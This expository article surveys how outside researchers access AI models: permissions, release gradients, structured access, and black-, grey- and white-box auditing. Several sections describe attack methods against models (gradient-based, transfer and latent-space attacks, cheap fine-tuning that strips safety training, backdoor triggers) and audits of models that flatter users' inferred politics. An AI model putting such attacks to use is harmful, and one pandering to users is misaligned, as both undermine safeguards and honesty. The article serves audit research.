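# Graded taxonomies of model access for external AI research

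## What researchers can reach in a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own the most capable models, keep them on their own servers and let customers query them over the internet. Academics also want to study these models, as do independent testers who look for dangerous abilities before a release. What they can learn depends heavily on the access the company gives them. Taxonomies of model access are attempts to classify that access, some as a list and some as a scale from very little to a great deal.

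If a university group wants to study a company's model, "access" is too vague a term for what the company must allow, because a researcher could look at many places in the model and change many of its parts. A permission is one specific thing a researcher may do with a model or learn about it. An access profile is the full set of permissions that one researcher holds for one model. Most permissions correspond to a particular point in the model's working, so it helps to follow a prompt through the model.

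### From prompt to next token

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example prompt "So long and thanks for", and the model must supply the next word. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model works with. A short common word is usually one token, while a longer one may split into several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". The paper also lists the permissions researchers use and matches each with published studies that relied on it.

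The most basic permission on their list is to use a program to send prompts and read the output, since a careful experiment can need far more prompts than anyone would type into a chat window. Much research needs nothing else. One of their examples is a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, who tested how well people answer hard questions when they can consult an unreliable chatbot.

Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The list had 512 numbers in the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. Each token's list then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Transformers*, 2025). Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", attention adds information about both the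 chicken and the road to the numbers for "it". A second part, the feedforward network, then processes each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream.

All these intermediate values are activations. The model computes them afresh for every input, whereas its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it answers. A company can let researchers read activations, change them, or both. Belrose and colleagues (2023) read them, converting the residual stream at each layer into a guess at the next token to show how the prediction develops from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues (2022) changed them in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model. They copied activations from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another to find out which parts of the network performed a particular grammatical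 task.

Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers can change activations without seeing them first. For example, a researcher can set part of a network to zero (an ablation) and observe only the effect on the output.

Researchers can also study the weights themselves. Millidge and Black (2022), for instance, looked for meaning in a model's weight matrices. Access to the weights is much more sensitive if it includes a copy, since anyone who holds all the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the company can't monitor it.

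After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final list of numbers into logits: a raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin use a four-word vocabulary as an example, with logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to roughly 7.49, so the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the word with the highest logit, and raising it makes the probabilities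 more equal.

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. In the toy example, it would draw "all" a little less than half the time. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Several permissions concern the model's output. A researcher who sees only the finished text, and wants to know how likely the model was to write "all", has to run the prompt many times and count. A researcher with log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens) can get the answer from a single run. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) used log-probabilities to compare language models with people at predicting the next token. Sampling controls are a separate permission and include temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities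 together reach a chosen total. Bucknall and Trager cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022), on models that write critiques of text, as research that used these controls.

A researcher can also use prefill, which means writing the opening of the model's reply and letting the model carry on. This works because the model continues whatever text it is given. One prompt in Jurafsky and Martin asks whether a review is positive or negative and ends partway through the assistant's answer, on an open bracket, so the next token will very probably be the letter of one of the two choices.

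Companies sometimes withdraw these permissions. According to Bucknall and Trager, in August 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave ordinary customers some control over sampling, and OpenAI also returned log-probabilities for up to five of the most likely next tokens. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept custom temperature or top-p values and doesn't return log-probabilities. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set sampling parameters or use prefill can fail with an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026. Some experiments that anyone with a customer account could run on a leading model in 2023 would now need a special arrangement with the company.

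### Training and the versions it produces

Training starts by running the same computation on text where the next token is known. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a formula called the loss measures how far off it was. For language models the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy example, the loss is about 0.8 if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that", which the model gave a low probability. The training software then computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text.

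Researchers can use gradients without updating the model's weights. Nanda (2023) used them to estimate the effects of many activation swaps at once, whereas the method of Wang and colleagues tests swaps one by one. Researchers can also use gradients in attacks, to find which changes to an input would push the output furthest towards a forbidden answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists gradient-based attacks among the techniques that are impossible for an auditor who can only send queries.

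Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of data. It comes in several forms, and a company might permit one and refuse the others:

- In supervised fine-tuning the researcher supplies examples of the desired output. Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with text that paired model answers with feedback on them.
- Fine-tuning with a custom loss lets the researcher rewrite the measure of error itself, for example by adding a penalty for some behaviour. Bucknall and Trager put here the work of Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly.
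- With reinforcement learning there are no model answers to copy. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. Perez and colleagues (2022) compared models that had gone through different amounts of it.

A company can fine-tune a model on its own machines, using the researcher's data and returning only the new model's replies, so the researcher can change the model's weights without seeing them. Some projects require fine-tuning. One academic told Bucknall and Trager about a study of how a model behaves after fine-tuning, which was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune the model.

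Training also produces a series of models. The first and longest stage, pretraining on huge amounts of text, yields a base model, which continues text well but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions. Further stages teach it to follow instructions and then to prefer helpful, harmless answers. A copy saved at any point during training is called a checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied checkpoints to see when models develop attention components that continue repeated patterns, and whether the models get better at learning from their prompts at the same time.

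Researchers who test for dangerous abilities often care most about the helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this version gives a better idea of the upper limit of what the model can do. When the public version refuses a task, testers can't tell whether the model could have done it.

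Some permissions give researchers only information, such as what was in the training data or which training stages a model went through. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) needed to control the data itself to measure the effect of repeating part of it many times. Not knowing how a model was trained can spoil otherwise sound research. In 2022 a writer using the name janus explained some odd model behaviour on the assumption that the model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Several credible sources later reported that it had not been, so the explanation did not apply, although the observations were still valid.

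### The model and the system around it

A commercial chatbot gives users access to more than a model. The company usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the user does not see, before the user's question. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. Classifiers, which are separate programs and often models themselves, may check the incoming question and the outgoing answer. The model may also have tools such as web search, and a scaffold or harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and passes it the results. In November 2026 OpenAI began to offer some of its existing models with a harness for clinical questions, which sends their web searches to an index of medical sources. A test of that product could easily give different results from a test of the model alone.

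This matters most when an expected response is missing. If the university group asks a dangerous question and gets no useful answer, the model may lack the knowledge or may have been trained to refuse. The system prompt may also forbid the topic, or a classifier may have stopped the question before it reached the model. These causes can look the same from outside, and Casper and colleagues list the inability to study filters separately from the rest of the system as one of the main weaknesses of query-only audits. Researchers need separate permissions to address this. Charnock and colleagues list several, including permission to switch classifiers off, to see how they responded, and to read the system prompt. Newer systems add further complications. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs monitoring that can halt a conversation for review, so an experiment may stop for reasons outside the model.

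The model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer, is a borderline case because the model produces it but the company decides how much to show. Claude Haiku 5.5 returns none of that text by default and a summary on request. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the raw version as a separate permission, useful for telling whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. METR, an independent evaluator, had chain-of-thought access in a 2025 evaluation for OpenAI. The company also told METR that the evaluation's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, a modest example of access to information about a system.

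### Who, to which model, to do what

The permissions described so far cover what a researcher may do. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) separates this from decisions about which groups of people get access and which parts of the model, or information about it, they get access to. The three can vary independently. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to customers generally and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only to organisations it had verified. These releases differ mainly in who may use the model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for computer security has one tier that gives approved users general-purpose models and another, with separate approval, that offers models trained specially for security work. These tiers differ in both the users and the models, though both groups still send prompts and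 read replies.

The same model name can refer to different models over time. OpenAI moved the label "chat-latest" to a new snapshot in October 2026 and again in late November, so a researcher who used that label to repeat an October experiment in December would be testing a different snapshot.

Access frameworks often don't separate which versions of a model a researcher can reach from what the researcher can do with them. The table of model access in Charnock and colleagues lists the ability to query a model in the same row as checkpoints and helpful-only versions. But querying is an operation, while checkpoints and helpful-only versions are models a researcher can perform it on. One group might have ten checkpoints and only be able to prompt them, while another has just the final model but can inspect all its activations and gradients.

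A scale of access levels is supposed to show who has more access. Levels are ordered if anyone on a higher level can do everything that people on lower levels can, and something else besides. A single number then describes a researcher's position. The levels are not fully ordered if two researchers each hold a permission that the other lacks. For example, if one can fine-tune a model but cannot see its log-probabilities, and the other can do the reverse, neither ranks above the other. A ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared is called a partial order.

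Even where levels of access can be ranked, a higher level is not necessarily more useful. Kembery and colleagues warn that the phrase "spectrum of access" can suggest that the uses of a model grow in step with access to it, or in the same way across fields. A group that wants to count how often a chatbot refuses medical questions, for example, gains little from access to gradients and may well benefit more from a larger allowance of prompts.

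## Release gradients and structured access

Frameworks commonly rank access to AI models by how far developers have released them. The scale runs from models a company keeps to itself to models anyone can download, along with the data and code used to produce them. These frameworks mostly address developers deciding what to publish, and outside researchers are one of several groups the decision affects.

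### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delays gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each size before it released the next. By November the company had found little evidence of misuse, although it was mainly watching public forums and warned that state-backed groups were much harder to monitor.

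While OpenAI was withholding the largest version of GPT-2, a student in Munich replicated the model but decided not to publish the result. A group at Brown University published its own replication, partly to prove that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding the largest version could not keep the technology from motivated people, since OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions.

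Before the public release, OpenAI gave four partner institutions access to GPT-2 under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface for generating text, or both. Their projects required different permissions. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, which required only generated text. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's output is still detectable after fine-tuning on specialised text, which required fine-tuning the model. The agreements took extensive negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was "no standardizable model sharing approach".

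OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering findings.

### Structured access

Staged release still ends in publication, which is permanent. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes an alternative in which the developer never hands the model over. Structured access means controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. The controls are meant to stop people from using the system harmfully and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. Both are easier to prevent if the model stays on the developer's servers, because users then have no copy to alter.

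Shevlane distinguishes between information and tools. Earlier debates about publication focused on which information to share, such as a paper, the code, the weights or a small version of the model. He calls this selective disclosure and counts GPT-2's staged release as an example. He argues that it has no "sweet spot" because information that lets outsiders do useful work with a model also tends to let them misuse it, and the developer cannot take it back. But an AI model is also a tool, and people can use a tool without owning it. If a customer uses a hosted model to write phishing emails, the developer can close the account, whereas it could not cut off a customer who had the weights.

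Structured access is meant to be a middle way between secrecy and publication. A secret model is hard to misuse, but outsiders can't benefit from it or check it. In a forum post, *Sharing powerful AI models*, Shevlane wrote that structured access should both prevent misuse and enable safety-relevant research. He called OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 a good early example, but thought developers could go further, for instance by letting researchers study a model's internals without giving them a copy.

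Shevlane discusses the objection that structured access centralises power. The developer decides who may study its model and how, and may not welcome research that could embarrass it. The board proposed in 2021 would reduce that conflict of interest, because somebody else would choose the researchers.

Structured access also covers very different arrangements. A developer can prevent unauthorised modification by refusing all fine-tuning, or by running the fine-tuning on its own servers and checking the results. Both fit Shevlane's definition, but only the second lets outside researchers study how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards.

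### Solaiman's six levels

The lead author of the GPT-2 report, Irene Solaiman, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels, drawn from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022:

- Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the companies had announced but not released.
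- Gradual or staged. The developer releases the system in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Stability AI began this way in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.
- Hosted. People use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers and can usually do little more than enter a prompt and read the output. Midjourney, another image generator, worked through a website and a chat bot.
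- Cloud-based or API. An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's own software send requests to the model. GPT-3's first API allowed only queries, while others also allow fine-tuning.
- Downloadable. Users can run the model on their own machines, but the developer withholds some components, such as the training data. Meta's OPT-175B is an example.
- Fully open. Anyone can download every component, including the training data. GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, is at this level, as is BLOOM, a multilingual model that over 1,000 researchers built together.

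Developers can separately choose to gate hosted, API or downloadable access, which means restricting it to people they have approved. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads because an approved user can pass the weights to someone else.

Solaiman argues that as a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more easily, but the developer has less control over the risks. Only the developer can research a fully closed system, which concentrates power in a few rich companies. An API supports more research than a hosted interface and still lets the developer log activity and limit the number of requests. Downloadable models support still more research, but their developers can hardly trace misuse, and users can switch off the safety filters. Solaiman supports these claims with examples and earlier literature but does not measure how much researchers learn at each level.

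Staged release fits poorly on this scale because it is a schedule, whereas the other levels describe what people can do at a given moment. In June 2019, anyone could download the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, but the public could not use the largest version. Solaiman places systems according to their original release and notes that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable. The gradient is therefore a better guide to what a developer decided at launch than to what a researcher can do today.

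### Grading the risk at each level

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts Solaiman's gradient to examine how risk changes with access. It drops staged release and adds a level for models known only through a technical paper. It divides API access into query access, which returns only outputs, and modular access, which also gives researchers some information about the model's components or training. It also divides downloads by whether users must register or apply.

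| Level | Race to the bottom | Malicious use | Capability overhang | Compliance failure | Human out of the loop | Reinforcing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| 1. Paper publication | Medium | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 2. Query API | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low | High |
| 3. Modular API | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
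| 4. Gated download | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 5. Non-gated download | High | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium |
| 6. Fully open | High | High | High | High | High | Medium |

A race to the bottom here means that developers cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors. Capability overhang refers to abilities that a model's developers did not foresee. Compliance failure means that the rules and safeguards meant to control the model's use break down.

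The matrix is best read as organised expert opinion from 2023. Its ratings came from six months of closed meetings with AI developers, researchers and practitioners, along with a survey, interviews and the institute's own research. The working group revised the matrix over many rounds of debate and relied on its members' judgement where it found no literature. That included the whole "human out of the loop" column, because no known study had identified such an outcome. The race-to-the-bottom ratings also rest on the assumption that the developer of the most widely adopted model takes the market from its rivals.

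The high risk of malicious use for fully open models is one of the few ratings supported by an experiment. Brammer cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B. They needed the weights, which a downloadable model can supply even if its developer keeps the training data private. The experiment is good evidence that releasing weights adds risk, but it doesn't show that a fully open model is riskier than a downloadable one.

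Brammer concludes that most of the risks increase with access, though some individual ratings don't follow that pattern. The risk of capability overhang is lower for both kinds of API than for a published paper, because the developer can track what API users do and cut them off. Query access has the worst rating for bias, since a biased model may reach millions of people who cannot examine it. Modular access is rated slightly better, partly because its users are fewer and more expert.

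The matrix covers only risks, so a company deciding whether to give a university deeper access can't use it to estimate what the university might learn. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, includes a newer access–risk matrix that is more relevant to that decision because it deals with outside evaluation of closed models.

### Counting the released components

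White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, look at what a developer has published and under which licence. They were responding to companies that call a model "open source" after releasing little more than its weights. Their framework has 17 components, which they sort into three classes:

- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents describing the model and its data.
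- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting software.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research paper and checkpoints from the middle of training.

Each class includes everything required for the class below. A release that lacks one required component falls to a lower class, whatever else it contains. Suppose one developer publishes its final weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints but withholds its training code, while another publishes only the weights and the basic documents. Both get Class III, although only the first gives researchers what they need to study how the model's behaviour developed during training.

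Licences matter as much as components. Almost every component needs a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, though the training data may have any licence or none. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, so White and colleagues call it "source-available" rather than open, while Solaiman puts it at the most open level. This disagreement matters little to a researcher who wants to read BLOOM's activations, since the weights are available either way, but more to someone who wants to build a product on the model or redistribute a modified version.

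White and colleagues say their classes measure how complete a release is, and they warn against reading the classes as a gradient of openness. Developers classify their own models, and others can dispute the result. Models that companies offer only through an API get no class, so the framework cannot distinguish between one that returns log-probabilities and one that returns only text.

### From available to usable

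*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), published two years after Solaiman proposed the gradient, argues that release is only the starting point for access. It distinguishes availability, whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, whether people can do anything with it. Accessibility has three axes. Resourcing covers hardware and the cost of storing, running and adapting a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, fine-tuning, licences and the skill users need. Utility covers qualities such as the languages a model handles well, the length of text it accepts and the thoroughness of its documentation.

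Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published, show how much resourcing can matter. At the original precision, each of the model's 405 billion weights takes up two bytes, so the model needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, and the longest inputs need another 123. An NVIDIA H100 processor has 80 gigabytes and cost around $25,000 in early 2025. A laboratory would need 12 of them, at about $300,000, before paying for servers or electricity. Storing the weights less precisely cuts the minimum to eight processors and $200,000. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes, which would require 41 processors and about a million dollars.

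Laboratories can rent processors instead, and some cheaper fine-tuning methods adjust only a small part of the model. A small university group may still get more done with a closed model. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Solaiman and colleagues report that customers could fine-tune both closed models in their comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. However, the group could not host either model itself, so it depended on Anthropic or OpenAI to keep the same version available.

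Solaiman and colleagues do not combine the three axes into a score or explain how to weigh a cheaper model against one with better documentation. They also use the term "depth of access" for how much of each component an outside researcher or auditor can reach. They say that the right depth depends on the research and that interpretability work (the study of how a model computes its answers) often needs the weights. They leave it to further work to determine which research is most urgent and what access it requires.

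### What a release level tells a researcher

Release is still a sensible place to start because release decisions are mostly public, and anyone can compare them without seeing a private contract. In 2023, Solaiman charted five years of these decisions and found that systems tended to be open until GPT-2's staged release, after which large companies increasingly closed theirs. Few outsiders have the information needed to make a similar chart of the permissions that individual laboratories have negotiated.

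Some release decisions are also nearly impossible to reverse. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights leaked online about a week after the company began taking requests. A company that offers an API can change its terms at any time, as OpenAI did when it stopped returning log-probabilities with GPT-6 Astra. But a researcher who has downloaded a model can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later.

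Researchers can infer a good deal about their access from the release level at either end of the scale. They cannot access a fully closed model without a special arrangement. If they have a model's weights and enough hardware, they can read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model without asking anyone.

Hosted models, which include the most capable ones, are much harder to place. The query-only GPT-3 of 2020 and a model that customers can fine-tune both belong at the API level of Solaiman's gradient. Brammer's second API level, modular access, does not solve this problem because by definition it includes controls that prevent fine-tuning. A hosted model that customers can fine-tune but not inspect, a common commercial arrangement, has no obvious level in Brammer's scheme. Even the downloadable levels are uncertain, because Brammer allows developers to withhold the weights,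 which many researchers would want from a download.

Public release levels also omit access granted under private agreements, such as when an evaluator like METR sees a closed model's raw chain of thought. Similarly, four institutions were studying the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 before its public release.

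## The black-box, grey-box and white-box ladder

Outsiders can learn very different things about two hosted models through similar interfaces if one returns only text and the other shows activations. Casper and colleagues therefore classify access by what a person can see and do inside a system. They wrote about auditors, who test AI systems for risks, but academic researchers need similar permissions. Most of the vocabulary comes from software testing.

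### Roots in software testing

A software tester who treats a program as a black box looks only at its inputs and outputs. More than 50 years ago, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated the weakness of this approach in *Notes on Structured Programming* with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications (about 18 quadrillion) would have taken over 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds each. A tester can check only a tiny sample, so whole classes of difficult multiplications may go untested. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness requires looking at the mechanism's structure.

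The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines grey-box and white-box testing by how much the tester knows. In its glossary, grey-box testing, also called *focused testing*, assumes some knowledge of the internal structure. White-box testing, or *comprehensive testing*, assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of it.

With an ordinary program, a tester can get that knowledge by reading the source code. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, so researchers have to run computations on them. The categories in Casper and colleagues accordingly cover operations as well as knowledge:

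- Black-box access lets people design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens or some of the activations.
- White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model.
- De facto white-box access lets people run any white-box method on the model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights. Casper and colleagues class it as a very light grey.
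- Outside-the-box access means information about how a company developed and deployed the system, including its training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

The last two terms are their own additions.

### Which techniques each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues match these categories to 14 evaluation techniques, plus the ability to copy the weights. Grouped by what each one requires, they look like this:

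| Requirement | Techniques | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Test sets; manual, transfer-based and gradient-free attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token probabilities | Probability-guided attacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradients | Gradient-based and hybrid attacks | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights or activations | Latent-space attacks; mechanistic interpretability | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
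| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning evaluations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Background information | Reviews of methods and data; tests that complement the developer's own; use of source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unrestricted access | Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

An attack here is an input, or a change to the model's internal values, designed to make the system fail. In a manual attack, a person writes the prompt. A gradient-free attack uses software to try many variations and keep the ones that work. Researchers who can't see a model's gradients can also use an open model's gradients to develop an attack, then try it on the closed model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were transfer attacks of this kind.

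More access gives an attacker better feedback when searching for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. If the model only returns a refusal, the attacker can't tell whether a new wording came close to succeeding. Token probabilities show whether the forbidden answer has become more likely, and gradients indicate which changes to try next. Hybrid attacks combine methods, for example by using gradients to improve a prompt that a person wrote. Latent-space attacks alter the activations instead of the prompt, and mechanistic interpretability traces how the activations lead to the answer.

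The scheme works as a ladder because each kind of access in the table, from black-box to white-box, allows every technique of the previous one and at least one more. Black-box access allows four techniques, grey-box five, de facto white-box ten and full white-box eleven. The eleventh is copying the weights, which doesn't test anything, so an auditor loses no evaluation technique by accepting de facto access, provided the interface is flexible enough to run any method. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both this flexible and secure is an open research problem.

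The grey-box column is a simplification. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that grey-box access varies in degree, and they chose token probabilities because they are a common example. By their definition, a researcher who can see some activations but no probabilities also has grey-box access, but couldn't run the one attack that separates the grey-box column from the black-box column.

### Why queries are not enough

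There are more possible short prompts than there were possible inputs to Dijkstra's multiplier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model can receive about 10^94 different 20-token prompts. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without additional assumptions, guarantee that there are none.

An auditor who tests a random sample of prompts from ordinary conversations can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the auditor tests 3,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is below 5% when p is more than about 0.001. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations go wrong. On a service with a million conversations a day, that could still mean hundreds of daily failures. The estimate also doesn't apply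 to people who deliberately search for a failure, since their prompts look nothing like the random sample. The sample would also be unlikely to reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The choice of queries can also distort the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that audits of political bias partly measure how models adapt to the person who seems to be asking. In one test, the model names the answer the asker probably wants, then gives its own. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the audit questions can correct the outputs on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

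An auditor with black-box access also cannot see the system's filters. The auditor may therefore learn little from the tests about how the model would behave if its weights leaked and someone ran it without those filters.

Access to a model's internals lets auditors run different kinds of tests. Gradient methods are hard to apply to text because words are discrete, but latent-space attacks can use gradients directly because they change activations, which vary continuously. A prompt affects the answer only through the activations, so if an auditor searches hard for activation changes that cause a failure and finds none, that is some evidence that no prompt will cause it either. In 2024, most of the support for this inference came from image models. Auditors can also fine-tune the model to test whether a small number of new examples brings back a harmful ability that safety training had only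 suppressed.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. White-box methods tend to find other failures, such as nonsense strings that nobody would think to type.

Explanations are also harder to get without access to a model's internals. If an automated system rejects a loan application, an auditor can change one detail at a time and see whether the decision changes, but such methods often misidentify the cause. A language model can explain its own decision, but the explanation tends not to match the computation behind it. Gradients and activations give the auditor direct evidence about that computation. In its summary of the paper by Casper and colleagues, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation where three of them worked, says that an auditor who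 understands why a model behaves well can trust the model more than one who has only observed its behaviour.

### Reading a user's politics from the model

Casper and colleagues illustrate the argument with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. In their example, an auditor worries that a chatbot will respond differently to users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal.

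An auditor with black-box access can ask the same question under both labels and compare the answers. Newer tests refine this design. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies separately whether the user discloses a political identity and whether they state an opinion, to measure how strongly each affects the answer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had participants rate how closely explanations of political topics reflected their views, with and without their own conversation histories as context. Black-box tests have found sycophancy. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that models accommodate conservative users more than liberal ones when the prompt states the user's identity. But if a test finds no sycophancy, that result covers only the questions and wordings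 tested.

With access to activations, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a fact from the model's internal values. They might collect 1,000 conversations, half with a user who claims to be conservative and half with one who claims to be liberal, and record the activations at one point in the model. A simple probe then computes:

P(conservative) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

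Here h is the list of activations and w · h is a weighted sum of them. The auditor trains the probe on 800 of the conversations to set the weights w and the constant b, then checks its predictions on the other 200. Guessing would get about half of those 200 right.

Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could use the model's activations to tell the two groups apart, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model will reliably avoid this type of sycophancy. The model computes its answer from its activations, so if they contain no information about the user's politics, the answer can't depend on the user's politics, even in ways the auditor never thought to measure.

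One failed probe is much weaker evidence than that. It might miss information stored in a pattern that no weighted sum can pick out. With 200 test conversations, a score of 50% also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the probe could easily miss a faint signal. The auditor has only a finite set of conversations, so the model's behaviour on very different ones remains uncertain.

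The location of the probe matters even more. The words "conservative" and "liberal" have different embeddings, so a probe placed on either word would succeed almost automatically. A probe on the last token of the prompt might fail even though the model could still use the earlier word through attention while writing its answer. At most, an auditor could show that the information doesn't reach the parts of the computation that shape the answer.

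A negative result would also apply only to the signal the auditor tested. Users reveal their politics in other ways, and a model could agree with someone's opinion on taxes without representing them as conservative.

A successful probe doesn't prove sycophancy either. A model must track what users say about themselves to answer follow-up questions, and it might still explain tax policy identically to both groups. To test whether the information affects the answer, the auditor could change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes. Casper and colleagues call methods for studying internal representations imperfect, and their example is best read as a test to run alongside the paired questions.

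### Information beside the ladder

Outside-the-box access is separate from the sequence formed by the other four columns and can accompany any level of the ladder. Someone with a model's weights can run every test on the model itself and still not know what text the company trained it on, and someone who has read all the training records may have no way to prompt the model.

Background information helps an auditor decide where to look. If a company collected human feedback from an unrepresentative group, for instance, Casper and colleagues suggest checking the model for that group's biases. Internal test results show what the company has already examined, so the auditor can focus on something else. Training data can help trace a harmful behaviour to its source or determine whether the company used copyrighted work. Code can save the auditor time, because finding good settings for fine-tuning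 can take weeks and the developer has usually done it already.

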